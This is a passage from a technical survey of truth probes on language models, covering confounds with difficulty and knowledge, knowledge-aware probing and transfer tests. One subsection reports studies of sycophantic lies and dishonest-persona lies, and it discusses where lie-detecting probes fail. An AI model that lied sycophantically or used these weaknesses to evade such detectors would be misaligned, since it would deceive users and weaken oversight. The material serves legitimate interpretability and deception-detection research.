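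## Experiments on whether a probe reads truth, knowledge or difficulty

Filtering the questions used to fit a probe changes the probe itself, because it can change which property the probe detects, whereas filtering the test questions changes how a model appears without changing its scores.

Suppose a researcher asks a model 1,000 questions, marks each answer right or wrong, and fits a probe that predicts the marks well. At least four properties could explain the result:

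- **Truth:** this particular answer is true.
- **Knowledge:** the model has learned the fact that the question asks about, whichever answer it gives this time.
- **Likelihood:** the answer is the kind of text the model expects to follow the question.
- **Ease:** almost any model would get the question right.

Truth, the model's knowledge, ease and textual likelihood usually occur together. For example, nearly every model knows that Paris is the capital of France, and "Paris" is also the most likely text after the question. An ordinary question set therefore doesn't determine which of these properties a probe learns, just as the fitting set of affirmative truths and negated falsehoods didn't in the section on statistics. To separate the properties, researchers need questions on which the properties differ, such as a question that one model gets right and a similar model gets wrong.

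A probe could plausibly be reading truth, knowledge or difficulty. *Learning More from Less* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 that estimated a question's difficulty from a model's hidden states, often more reliably than the model's explicit judgement. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applies truth probes to false statements that people of a past era believed, and acknowledges that the probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

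A probe can also rely on a much cruder shortcut in the question set. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes benchmarks that combine easy questions about older events with questions about events after the model's training cutoff. "Correct" then means almost the same as "before the cutoff", so a probe could succeed by detecting mentions of 2025. The paper adds obscure pre-cutoff questions that the model still gets wrong. It also fits a logistic regression on features of the prompt alone, such as year, subject, length and keywords, and treats a probe's performance as evidence about the model's internal information only to the extent that it exceeds this baseline.

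### Predicting "I know" from the question

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to separate what a model knows from how easy a question is. They trained models to predict, before answering a question, the probability that they would get it right. They sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They added a small output to the model for this prediction and retrained the whole model with it, so the method is more flexible than a probe on fixed activations.

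One version of a 52-billion-parameter model trained on trivia questions alone, and another trained on trivia, arithmetic, Python programming and LAMBADA, a test of story completion. Neither trained on GSM8K's maths problems.

| Tested on | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, trivia only | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
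| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The version trained on trivia ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its probabilities for them were poorly calibrated. On LAMBADA it gave low scores to almost every question. Broader training improved calibration on GSM8K too, although the predictions went from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

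Good ranking on arithmetic doesn't show that the model has learned to recognise its own knowledge, because sums with long numbers are harder for any model and the length is visible in the question. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged that their model might be learning how hard a question is in general. They tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, that had the same architecture but different pretraining data. On the 650 trivia questions that only A got right, A's average score was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On the 826 that only B got right, A's average was 0.408 and B's was 0.477.

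Each model gave higher scores to the questions it could answer, by 0.055 for A and 0.068 for B. If the scores measured only general difficulty, both models would have given higher scores to the same group of questions. But A could have learned from its own results that it is good at film and bad at geography, and an outsider could learn the same thing from those results.

A second experiment addressed this by also training each model on the other's results. For predicting B's results, starting from B gave an AUROC of 0.872, compared with 0.846 when starting from A. For predicting A's results, both gave 0.863. Only B therefore had an advantage in predicting its own results.

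### Probes on another model's activations

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, ran a larger version of this comparison with linear probes. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with three datasets of factual questions and two of maths problems. They trained several probes to predict whether Llama would answer a question correctly. One used Llama's activations at the end of the question, and the others used the activations of Gemma, Qwen and an embedding model (a model that turns text into vectors) for the same question. If Llama's activations contain private information, such as whether it has retrieved a fact, the probe trained on them should do best.

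On the full test sets, a model's own probe had no clear advantage over the best outside probe. The two did about equally well in maths for all three models, and on factual questions for two of them. Gemma's own probe was better by about 0.02 AUROC on factual questions. However, Gemma's activations were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other models' results, so they may just represent questions better.

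Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between models made a difference hard to see. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. An outside probe that perfectly detected whether Gemma would be right would therefore also predict Llama's result correctly on about 80% of factual questions, without any information specific to Llama.

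They therefore tested the probes again on disagreement subsets, which contain only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, the imaginary Gemma probe would be wrong about Llama's result every time.

They fitted the probes on all questions and used these subsets only for testing. If Llama and Gemma had opposite results on every question used for fitting, an outside probe could detect whether Gemma would be right and reverse the prediction. It would then predict Llama's results perfectly, again without information specific to Llama.

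On the disagreement subsets of all three factual datasets, the model's own probe did better for all three models, and every difference was statistically significant. It had no such advantage in maths. The factual advantage was close to zero in the early layers and became reliable from about layer 10 to 15.

#### How large the advantage is

Ashuach and colleagues put the factual advantage at about 5%. This appears to mean that the model's own probe closes about 5% of the gap between the outside probe's AUROC and a perfect score. The differences in AUROC are smaller. When the experiment was repeated with a 32-billion-parameter model as an additional outside source, the differences for the three original models ranged from 0.015 to 0.034, and two of the nine differences were no longer significant.

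The probes' absolute scores can be calculated from these figures. On TriviaQA, Gemma's own probe scored 0.034 higher than the best outside probe, which closed 6.8% of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC of 1. That distance was therefore 0.034/0.068 = 0.50, so the best outside probe had an AUROC of about 0.50 and Gemma's own probe had about 0.53. The same calculation gives between 0.50 and 0.57 for the models' own probes across the nine factual comparisons. These are averages over layers, but even the best layers reached only about 0.53 to 0.59.

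On the full TriviaQA test set, Gemma's own probe had an AUROC of about 0.75. These probes therefore seem to predict mostly difficulty that the models share, with only a weak signal specific to each model.

One objection is that disagreement questions are borderline cases, where the models are less certain and their activations might differ in a way that favours a model's own probe without involving private knowledge. Ashuach and colleagues reply that greater difficulty should hurt both kinds of probe equally, whereas the outside probes' performance fell more. The difference is small, though. From the full TriviaQA set to the disagreement subset, AUROC fell by about 0.23 for the best outside probe for Gemma and by about 0.22 for Gemma's own probe.

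The subset also puts outside probes at a disadvantage, because the better an outside probe detects its own model's success, the more often it is wrong on these questions. This may explain part of the gap. If so, the gap would still be evidence that activations contain information specific to a model, but it would exaggerate how much a model's own activations add.

Marking errors could have the opposite effect. For the factual datasets, software marked an answer as right if it contained an accepted name. Suppose the software mismarks 3% of each model's answers, independently, and the models truly disagree on 15% of questions. About a quarter of the apparent disagreements would then be marking errors, which would pull every AUROC towards 0.5 and make any real advantage look smaller.

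Ashuach and colleagues also replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns and fitted new probes on the resulting activations. On the factual datasets, the new probes kept between 54% and 75% of the original probes' performance above chance. On GSM1K, a set of arithmetic word problems, they did no better than guessing. Much of the factual signal may therefore reflect the model's familiarity with the people and things in a question. That would also fit the difference between subjects, since models have read about different things, while the difficulty of a word problem depends on its structure.

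### Knowledge-aware probing

A probe that receives only the question can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) studies probes that receive both the question and a proposed answer. It measures knowledge by pairing each of a question's $R$ right answers with each of its $W$ wrong answers. The measure, $K$, is the share of these $R \times W$ pairs in which the right answer scores higher. The ease of the question can't raise $K$, because it is the same for both answers in a pair.

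The probe can still learn the wrong property from the fitting set. Gekhman and colleagues divide examples into four cells by whether the model knows the answer and whether the proposed answer is right. The counts below are invented, for a model that answers each of 1,000 questions once. It knows the answer to 400 questions and gets 95% of them right. It guesses on the other 600 and gets 5% right.

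| | Model knows the answer | Model doesn't know the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Proposed answer is right** | A: 380 | C: 30 |
| **Proposed answer is wrong** | B: 20 | D: 570 |

Cells A and D contain 950 of the 1,000 answers. A probe that detects only whether the model knows the answer would classify 95% of the examples correctly, with an AUROC of about 0.95. But it would score right and wrong answers to the same question equally, so its $K$ would be no better than guessing.

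Knowledge-aware probing fits the probe only on cells A and B. Nobody can directly observe what a model knows, so Gekhman and colleagues assume that it probably knows the answer to a question if its greedy answer, produced by always picking the most probable next token, is correct. They keep only the questions the model answers correctly this way and use the greedy answer as the correct example.

For the wrong example, they sample 200 more answers at a high temperature, a setting that makes the model choose improbable tokens more often, and pick a wrong one at random, dropping the question if all the answers are right. This gives them 2,000 fitting questions for each model, 500 on each of four topics: who a person is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. Every question supplies one right and one wrong answer, so detecting whether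 the model knows the answer no longer helps the probe tell them apart.

They take the wrong answers from the model because it often assigns invented ones a low probability, so a probe fitted on true answers and invented false ones could succeed by detecting likelihood. Wrong answers that the model produced itself are at least somewhat likely under the model. *LUMOS*, by contrast, builds a pair for every question, so its fitting set also includes questions the model can't answer.

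#### The main result

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each. They dropped the roughly 8% of questions on which every sampled answer was right, but otherwise didn't select the test questions by whether the model knew the answer. For each question they collected the greedy answer and 1,000 sampled ones, and a separate language model graded them. They added the reference answer when it wasn't among those collected, which was the case for 64% of questions on average.

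In every combination of model and topic, the probe had a higher $K$ than three scores based on the model's output: the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked to check it. The probe's $K$ was on average 40% higher than that of the best output score, with a gap of 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong answer even though the model hadn't produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts.

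The gain in practice was smaller. The models' greedy answers were right 21.2% of the time, and choosing the answer with the highest probe score from the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. This method can only help when at least one of the samples is right.

A high $K$ also doesn't mean that the probe's scores work as probabilities. One test question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761. The probe ranked both right answers above all four wrong ones, which is a perfect $K$, but scored them 0.465 and 0.080. The highest-scoring wrong answer got 0.065. A cutoff of 0.5 would therefore reject all six answers, including the two right ones.

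### What the selection leaves untested

Gekhman and colleagues say they didn't test whether other fitting sets cause the problems they describe. They wanted to show that hidden knowledge exists, and one successful probe was enough for that. Their result therefore shows that a probe fitted on cells A and B can work, but not that it works better than one fitted on all four cells.

Their selection also doesn't completely remove likelihood. The right example is always the model's greedy answer and the wrong one comes from high-temperature sampling, so the right answer will usually be more probable. A probe that detected only "the answer this model would give" could do well on the fitting set but would do badly on the test questions, where that answer is usually wrong. The probe also ranked answers better than the model's own probabilities did, so it must have used something besides likelihood,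 but the experiment doesn't show how much.

Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, fitted two probes on the same activations, one to predict the correct option and the other to predict the option the model would choose. The size of the difference between these two properties depended on the questions.

On the science and maths subjects of MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B answered 54.7% of questions correctly. The probe for the correct option was only 0.2 points more accurate and agreed with the model on 91.1% of questions, so it must have repeated at least 80% of the model's mistakes. On TruthfulQA, which contains many questions about common misconceptions, the probe was 19.6 points more accurate than the model and agreed with it on only 62.1% of questions.

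A probe can gain accuracy without finding hidden knowledge, because it also learns from the labels. On BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, the right answer to about half the questions is that there isn't enough information to decide. Llama chose that option for only 13% to 27% of questions, depending on the topic, while the probes chose it for 38% to 51%. The probes could have gained accuracy just by learning that this option is often correct.

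#### Shortcuts within a question

Comparing answers to the same question removes differences in difficulty, but the answers can still differ in other ways. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that run text through the same layers several times, and predicts whether an answer will be correct before the model has stated it. Across questions, using the hidden states raised AUROC by about 0.05 over a baseline of token probabilities and question features. On 73 pairs of one right and one wrong attempt at the same question, the probe had an AUROC of 0.740 (95% interval 0.636 to 0.831), while the baseline picked the right attempt only 52% of the time.

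This suggests that the probe detects something beyond difficulty, but it may partly be detecting how close the model is to finishing. In a second set of 237 pairs, the right attempt reached its final answer later than the wrong one 78% of the time.

The wording of an answer can also reveal whether it is right. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that, when models generate their own answers, a baseline using ten features of the visible answer text matches or beats probes on hidden states. Gekhman and colleagues didn't include such a baseline. The 2026 paper avoids the problem with a task in which an ant moves around a grid and the model has to judge whether a proposed final position is correct. The wrong positions are the right answers to other questions in the set, so the position alone doesn't reveal whether it is correct, and a control using only the position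 scored exactly 0.500. On short paths, the probe scored 0.70 and the model's own output 0.59. On paths too long for the model to follow, the probe scored 0.58 and the output 0.54, which the paper treats as essentially no hidden knowledge.

The same paper warns that simple automatic marking can create a signal that probes detect and that can survive tests of transfer. For example, if software accepts only one wording, a probe might learn to detect that wording. When Gekhman and colleagues checked answers by hand, they found that exact matching had recognised only 19% to 40% of the right ones, depending on the topic. They still used exact matching to select questions for fitting the probe, where missing some right answers did little harm, but used a language model to mark the test answers.

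#### Questions the model can't answer

Knowledge-aware probing drops the questions in cells C and D from the fitting set, but a probe may still have to score answers to such questions later. By Gekhman and colleagues' selection standard, the model didn't know nearly four out of five of their test questions. The probe still ranked answers better than the output scores did, but the fitting set doesn't determine how high its scores should be on questions the model doesn't know.

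Some studies apply a similar filter to the test set. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) samples five answers from a model in its default role as a helpful assistant, and discards questions that the assistant doesn't answer correctly. This makes sense when testing for lies, since a false statement is only a lie if the model knows it is false. But the results don't show how a lie detector would score a false statement that the model believes, or one it has no information about.

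### Statements the model cannot know

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, kept unknown statements and gave them their own label. They argue that a statement's factual label may not match what the model has learned. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that has never encountered Bissau has no grounds to treat it as true or false. A probe trained on such labels may pick up the researcher's knowledge instead of the model's.

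A probe with only two labels has to place every statement somewhere between true and false. An unknown statement should ideally score near 0.5, but if the fitting set contains no such statements, nothing in the regression pushes their scores toward that value. A score of 0.5 is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the model lacks the information or that the probe fails to detect it.

To test this, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built three datasets, on the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Each contains true statements, false statements and statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which they labelled "neither". Each label includes both affirmative and negated statements, so the word "not" doesn't reveal the label.

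Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad ran 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Three of the probes, including the difference-of-means probe of Marks and Tegmark, learned only to separate true from false. Conformal prediction let these probes abstain. A result counted as "neither" if the prediction set didn't contain exactly one of the two labels. The probes still often classified invented statements confidently as true or false.

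Two probes fitted with all three labels (true, false and neither) did much better. One was an ordinary classifier on the last token. The other, designed by Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, examines every token and combines a separate detector for each label. Its directions for true and false had an effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions they span, of 1.93 out of a possible two. Exact opposites would span only one, so a low score for truth is not the same as evidence of falsehood.

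The comparison doesn't show that the new method alone caused the improvement, because only the three-label probes had invented statements in their fitting data. Even the ordinary classifier did much better than the two-label probes, so adding these statements probably accounts for a large part of the gain.

The "neither" label also may not capture a lack of knowledge. "Staakess" and "Marbate" are unfamiliar strings, so a probe could learn to detect strange names instead. Most gaps in a model's knowledge don't involve strange names. For example, a model may have no idea who an obscure but real novelist married, even if the question contains only ordinary names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say that researchers should validate the invented statements against more natural examples, such as events after a model's training data ends. Such events would bring back the problem of dates in the text,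 so it would be useful to add obscure older facts that the model gets wrong.

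## Tests of truth probes on questions unlike those they were fitted on

Researchers can check whether a probe tracks truth or only a shortcut by testing how well it transfers to kinds of questions that the fitting set didn't contain.

### The transfer matrix

A researcher with several labelled datasets can fit a probe on each one and test every probe on all of them. The results form a transfer matrix, whose entry $A_{ij}$ is the AUROC of the probe fitted on dataset $i$ and tested on dataset $j$. The diagonal entries, $A_{jj}$, come from held-out statements in the probe's own dataset.

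A low $A_{ij}$ could mean that the probe picked up the wrong feature. It could also mean that the model's activations on dataset $j$ contain little readable information about truth, so that no linear probe would do well there. The diagonal entry helps to tell these apart, because it comes from a probe whose fitting set matches the test. One useful summary is the share of that probe's performance above chance that carries over:

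$$R_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij} - 0.5}{A_{jj} - 0.5}.$$

Suppose a probe fitted on statements about cities has an AUROC of 0.60 on statements about medicines. If a probe fitted on medicines reaches only 0.62, then $R$ is 0.83 and the city probe detects most of what a linear probe could detect. If the medicine probe reaches 0.98, then $R$ is 0.21 and the city probe misses most of it.

An AUROC near 0, unlike one near 0.5, means that the probe ranks almost every false statement above almost every true one, so it must be detecting something whose correlation with truth reverses between the two datasets. Accuracy is harder to interpret than AUROC here, because it also depends on whether the cutoff still suits the new dataset.

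### Negated statements

Truth probes failed on negated statements in an early test of transfer. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) fitted probes, which were small neural networks, to LLaMA-30B's activations on short statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions. The probes classified scientific facts, a subject they hadn't been fitted on, with 81% to 83% accuracy, depending on the layer. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing.

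Levinstein and Herrmann then added the affirmative versions of the test facts to the fitting set, along with 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose to only 53–60%. If they used all the statements in their datasets, about 3% of the fitting set was negated. A flexible probe could have memorised so few exceptions, as in the shortcut experiments in the section on statistics.

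Contrast-consistent search, a method that uses no labels, had a similar problem. It takes pairs of a statement and its negation and looks for a probe whose scores for the two are far apart and add up to 1. A probe that detects truth would meet both conditions, but so would one that detects the word "not". In the last layer, the probe gave affirmative statements an average score of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, and its accuracy was 55%.

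#### Adding the opposite of every statement

Marks and Tegmark built their simple, unambiguous datasets partly in response to these results. They suspected that the probes had picked up a feature such as "close association", which, like the likelihood of the text, correlates with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones.

Their difference-of-means probe shows why adding opposites should help. Suppose the association feature is 1 for a closely associated pair and −1 for any other pair. Its mean is then 1 for true affirmative statements and −1 for false ones, and these values are reversed for negated statements. With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the mean is 0 for both true and false statements, so association drops out of the difference between the two means and truth remains.

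Fitting probes on both statements and their opposites mostly improved transfer to other datasets. Adding negated statements about cities improved average transfer, largely because the probes did better on negated statements about Spanish words. Combining "x is larger than y" with "x is smaller than y" also helped on datasets with quite different structures. Probes fitted on this combination were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish words for both LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B.

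#### A baseline that sees only the words

Transfer tests sometimes need a baseline other than chance. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) fits a classifier on the wording of the same statements, without model activations, and tests its transfer. When fitted on city statements and tested on their negations, this classifier has an accuracy of 0.35. When fitted on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements, its accuracy is 0.00, presumably because a large first number indicates truth in one dataset and falsehood in the other.

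On that second transfer, Marks and Tegmark's difference-of-means probe had an accuracy of 0.07 for LLaMA-2-13B and 0.55 for LLaMA-2-70B. The 13B probe therefore did hardly better than one that relied on wording. The 70B probe's accuracy was close to chance, but far above what wording alone would produce. The larger model's probe may have mixed truth with a number cue that favored the opposite answers.

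#### The layer and the model

Transfer to negations also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted linear probes on affirmative city statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on held-out affirmative statements. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, but probes from the middle layers transferred well.

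Poulis and colleagues explain this by splitting the differences between true and false statements into two directions. One keeps its sign when a statement contains "not" and the other reverses. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and the stable one for about 10%. Their shares were equal at layer 12, and by the middle layers the stable direction dominated. A researcher who looked only at held-out affirmative statements would have had no reason to prefer a middle layer to layer 5.

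The choice of layer can't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because they used three of the last nine layers of a 60-layer model. Their more flexible probes and the ambiguity of some of their statements may have contributed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that the model matters more than the type of probe, and tests this on models from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B. It counts any AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level, as successful transfer. That is a low standard for a probe intended for practical use.

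### Fitting on many kinds of task

Negation is only one of many ways that questions can differ, and researchers can't add the opposite of every possible feature to the fitting data. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, tried fitting probes on varied datasets instead. They began with a probe fitted only on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, because earlier researchers had often fitted probes on it. The probe was 82.3% accurate on held-out TruthfulQA questions but averaged only 54.4% on eight other datasets. Asking the model whether the answers were correct gave 63.3%.

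They then collected 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task, and used 41 of them for fitting. The eight test datasets covered short factual answers, summaries and sentence completion. The table shows the average accuracy on these eight for LLaMA-2-7B-chat.

| Fitting set | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4% | 50.7% |
| 41 datasets, all from other kinds of task | 69.2% | 70.5% |
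| The same, plus other datasets for the test task | 71.4% | 69.5% |
| All of these, plus the test dataset itself | 79.1% | 71.6% |

Liu and colleagues report that fitting on TruthfulQA alone lost 25 points, which matches the gap between the highest and lowest figures in the logistic regression column. The TruthfulQA probe's margin above chance was 15% of the margin achieved by the probe fitted with data from the test datasets, while the probe fitted on other kinds of task reached 66%.

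The variety of datasets mattered much more than the number of examples from each. Ten examples from each dataset, about 410 in total, gave results comparable to 800 from each. This fits the statistical argument that more examples of the same kind can't separate two features that always occur together.

However, fitting a probe on varied datasets doesn't remove a shortcut that all of them share. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write the wrong answers for many of the datasets, so a probe could have gained accuracy by detecting GPT-4's style. This is unlikely to be the main reason for the probes' accuracy, because the difference-of-means probe fitted on other kinds of task was still 71% to 83% accurate on SciQ, Story Cloze and COPA, three multiple-choice test sets that come with their own wrong answers.

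An informal study posted on a forum in 2024 reached a more optimistic conclusion. It fitted about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13B-chat, using eight methods, 18 datasets and ten layers. In the middle and later layers, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80% of the accuracy of probes fitted on the target dataset, and the best recovered 93%. These percentages are not adjusted for chance. If a probe fitted on the target dataset is 80% accurate, guessing with 50% accuracy already recovers 62.5% of its accuracy. The 93% figure is also the highest from about 1,500 probes, so it may be partly luck.

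### Typos, word order and translation

These experiments all keep the probe fixed and change the test set. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) instead fitted new probes on altered statements and tested them on statements with the same alteration. If such a probe fails, the information must have become harder to read from the activations, because the fitting and test sets match.

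The researchers altered statements by adding typos and stray punctuation, rearranging them into the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, and translating them into French and Spanish. They measured how unfamiliar the altered statements were by their perplexity, which is high when a model gives a text a low probability. They tested ten models from four families on four datasets.

On unaltered simple statements, probes on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. As perplexity rose, AUROC fell for linear probes, for neural-network probes and for a method that asks the model directly. Translation lowered AUROC more than expected from the perplexity of the translated text. Restricting the MMLU questions to those the model had answered correctly raised AUROC, but did not much change how quickly it fell as perplexity rose.

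In this experiment, a neural-network probe fitted on negated statements separated true from false about as well as one fitted on the originals. Haller and colleagues conclude that Levinstein and Herrmann's failure came from the fitted probe, not the model's activations. A better fitting set can therefore solve the negation problem but recover only part of the performance lost to typos.

The results are weaker evidence about ordinary rephrasing. Software made all the changes, and a typo in a city's name can remove the information the statement depends on. Haller and colleagues didn't test natural paraphrases because these are difficult to generate reliably. The effect of model size is also uncertain. The neural-network probes degraded the most on Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model, but the method that asks the model directly became slightly more robust with size.

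### From easy questions to hard ones

People can label easy questions reliably, but they most want to use probes on questions they can't answer themselves. It is therefore especially important to test whether probes fitted on easy questions also work on hard ones.

Early results on generalizing from easy questions to hard ones were encouraging. In 2023, Alex Mallen and Nora Belrose fine-tuned models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes fitted on easy questions still recovered much of the information the models contained about the correct answers to harder ones. In 2024, Peter Hase and colleagues reported that models adapted using easy questions often did nearly as well on hard questions as models adapted using hard ones. The researchers measured hardness in several ways, including school grade level.

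Poulis and colleagues found a limit to this. They define difficulty as the number of steps needed to check a statement, rather than the share of questions the model gets wrong. Their simplest statements place one city in one country. Harder ones add a negation or combine two facts, and the hardest require counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. All use the same facts about cities, so missing knowledge shouldn't explain a failure. A separate series uses sums with one, two or three operations.

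Transfer became much worse after only a few added steps. Probes fitted on the counting and arithmetic statements also needed later layers than probes for simple facts, so a layer chosen for those may be too early for counting and arithmetic. One counting task behaved like simple recall, probably because it listed only two cities and the model could check each one separately.

These results may be consistent with the earlier ones. A question can be hard because few people know the answer, even if a model that has learned the answer can retrieve it in one step. A probe fitted on easy facts may work on such questions and still fail on those that require the model to store intermediate results. Someone who plans to use a probe on hard questions needs to know which of these two kinds the questions are.

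Poulis and colleagues found that prompting the model to assess whether a statement was correct substantially changed the direction of the probes and could improve their transfer to factual statements.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

In February 2026, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested transfer across kinds of truth as well as across subjects. They used five:

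- **Definitional:** "A triangle has three sides."
- **Empirical:** "Water boils at 100°C at sea level."
- **Logical:** "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C."
- **Fictional:** "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor."
- **Ethical:** judgements about whether an action is wrong.

The ethical set had 4,000 examples, and each of the others had about 1,200, half of them true. A language model wrote all the statements except the ethical ones. It produced false versions by adding "not", changing quantities or substituting wrong information.

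Two more datasets contained lies. To collect sycophantic lies, Ying and colleagues asked a model science and maths questions, then asked them again with an invented biography of an expert who preferred a particular answer. If the model changed its answer to agree with the expert, they counted this as a lie. They paired each lie with a case with the same question and biography, but where the expert preferred the model's original answer.

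For expectation-inverted lies, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues labelled true statements as lies.

#### Results on Llama-3.3-70B

Within each dataset, the probes had an AUROC above 0.95. Probes fitted on any of the five kinds of truth also transferred well to the others. For example, a probe fitted on definitional statements had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones. Ying and colleagues chose the layer and type of probe based on how well probes transferred among these five datasets, which may have raised the scores slightly.

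The same probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on both kinds of lie. Transfer in the other direction was also poor. A probe fitted on sycophantic lies had an AUROC of 0.60 on definitional statements, and probes fitted on expectation-inverted lies averaged about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. The reversed labels probably explain why the 0.28 average is so far below chance.

Ying and colleagues fitted one probe on all the datasets together, and it did about as well on each as the best individual probe. A single linear probe can therefore handle all of them, but this isn't evidence of transfer, because the fitting set included every kind of test question.

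The combined probe has to score "Paris is in France" as honest after an ordinary prompt and as a lie after the prompt about a dishonest person, so it also can't be detecting literal truth alone. It may be detecting whether a statement fits what the prompt asked for. The probes fitted on the five kinds of truth weren't detecting literal truth under that prompt either. Their AUROC on the reversed labels was 0.55, and it would have been near 0 if they were.

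The labels for sycophantic lies could have caused a similar problem. If the model's original answer was wrong and the expert's was right, changing to the expert's answer would be labeled a lie even though that answer was true. Ying and colleagues checked this by keeping only questions the model had originally answered correctly, and the results were essentially the same.

The training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant seems to contribute to the failure. In the raw version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes fitted on four of the kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies, compared with 0.62 in the chat version. Two Qwen models showed a similar change, but only with a stronger penalty on large weights. Even 0.74 is too low for reliable detection, so researchers still need examples of sycophantic lies in the fitting set.

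### A similarity measure that predicts transfer

A difference in direction between two probes only partly explains failed transfer. The usual measure of this difference is the cosine between the probes' weight vectors, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Ying and colleagues found cosines near zero for most pairs of datasets, including pairs with almost perfect transfer. Across all pairs, the cosine explained 56% of the variance in transfer AUROC ($R^2 = 0.56$).

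They replaced it with a version that weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

Here $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the weight vectors of the two probes, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test-set activations. This measure, called the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, explained 98% of the variance.

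A two-dimensional example shows how much the measures can differ. Let the weights be $w_A = (1, 10)$ and $w_B = (1, -10)$. The ordinary cosine is $(1 - 100)/101 = -0.98$, so the probes look like opposites. Suppose the test activations have variance 100 along the first dimension and 0.01 along the second, with no correlation between them. The numerator becomes $100 - 1 = 99$ and the denominator $100 + 1 = 101$, so the similarity is $+0.98$. The weights differ only in the second dimension, where the activations barely change, so the probes score the statements almost identically.

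Real activations have many such dimensions. Ying and colleagues estimate that their data effectively varied in fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. The fitting set barely constrains the weights in the other dimensions, so two probes can have very different weights there without producing different scores.

The Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two probes' logits on the test statements, because the covariance of those logits is $w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B$. If probe $B$ was fitted on the test dataset and separates it almost perfectly, a probe whose logits correlate strongly with those of $B$ will nearly always separate it too, which makes an $R^2$ of 0.98 less surprising.

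The measure has limited practical use because calculating it requires a probe fitted on the target dataset, and therefore labelled target questions. A researcher who has those can measure transfer directly. The result is valuable mainly because it shows that a low ordinary cosine between two truth probes is weak evidence that they detect different things.

### What failed transfer implies about the model

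Some researchers have concluded from failed transfer that language models have several separate notions of truth. The argument has three premises:

1. If a model had a general notion of truth, one direction in its activations would separate true from false statements of every kind.
2. A probe fitted on one kind of statement would find that direction.
3. Probes fitted on one kind of statement often fail on others.

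The failures are well documented, although some of them depend on the layer and the model. Ying and colleagues reject the assumption that a narrow fitting set would reveal a general direction. Fitting a probe on affirmative statements does not favor truth over close association, so the probe's failure on negations is little evidence about what else the activations contain. Probes improve when opposites are added to the fitting set and succeed when refitted on negated statements, which supports this interpretation.

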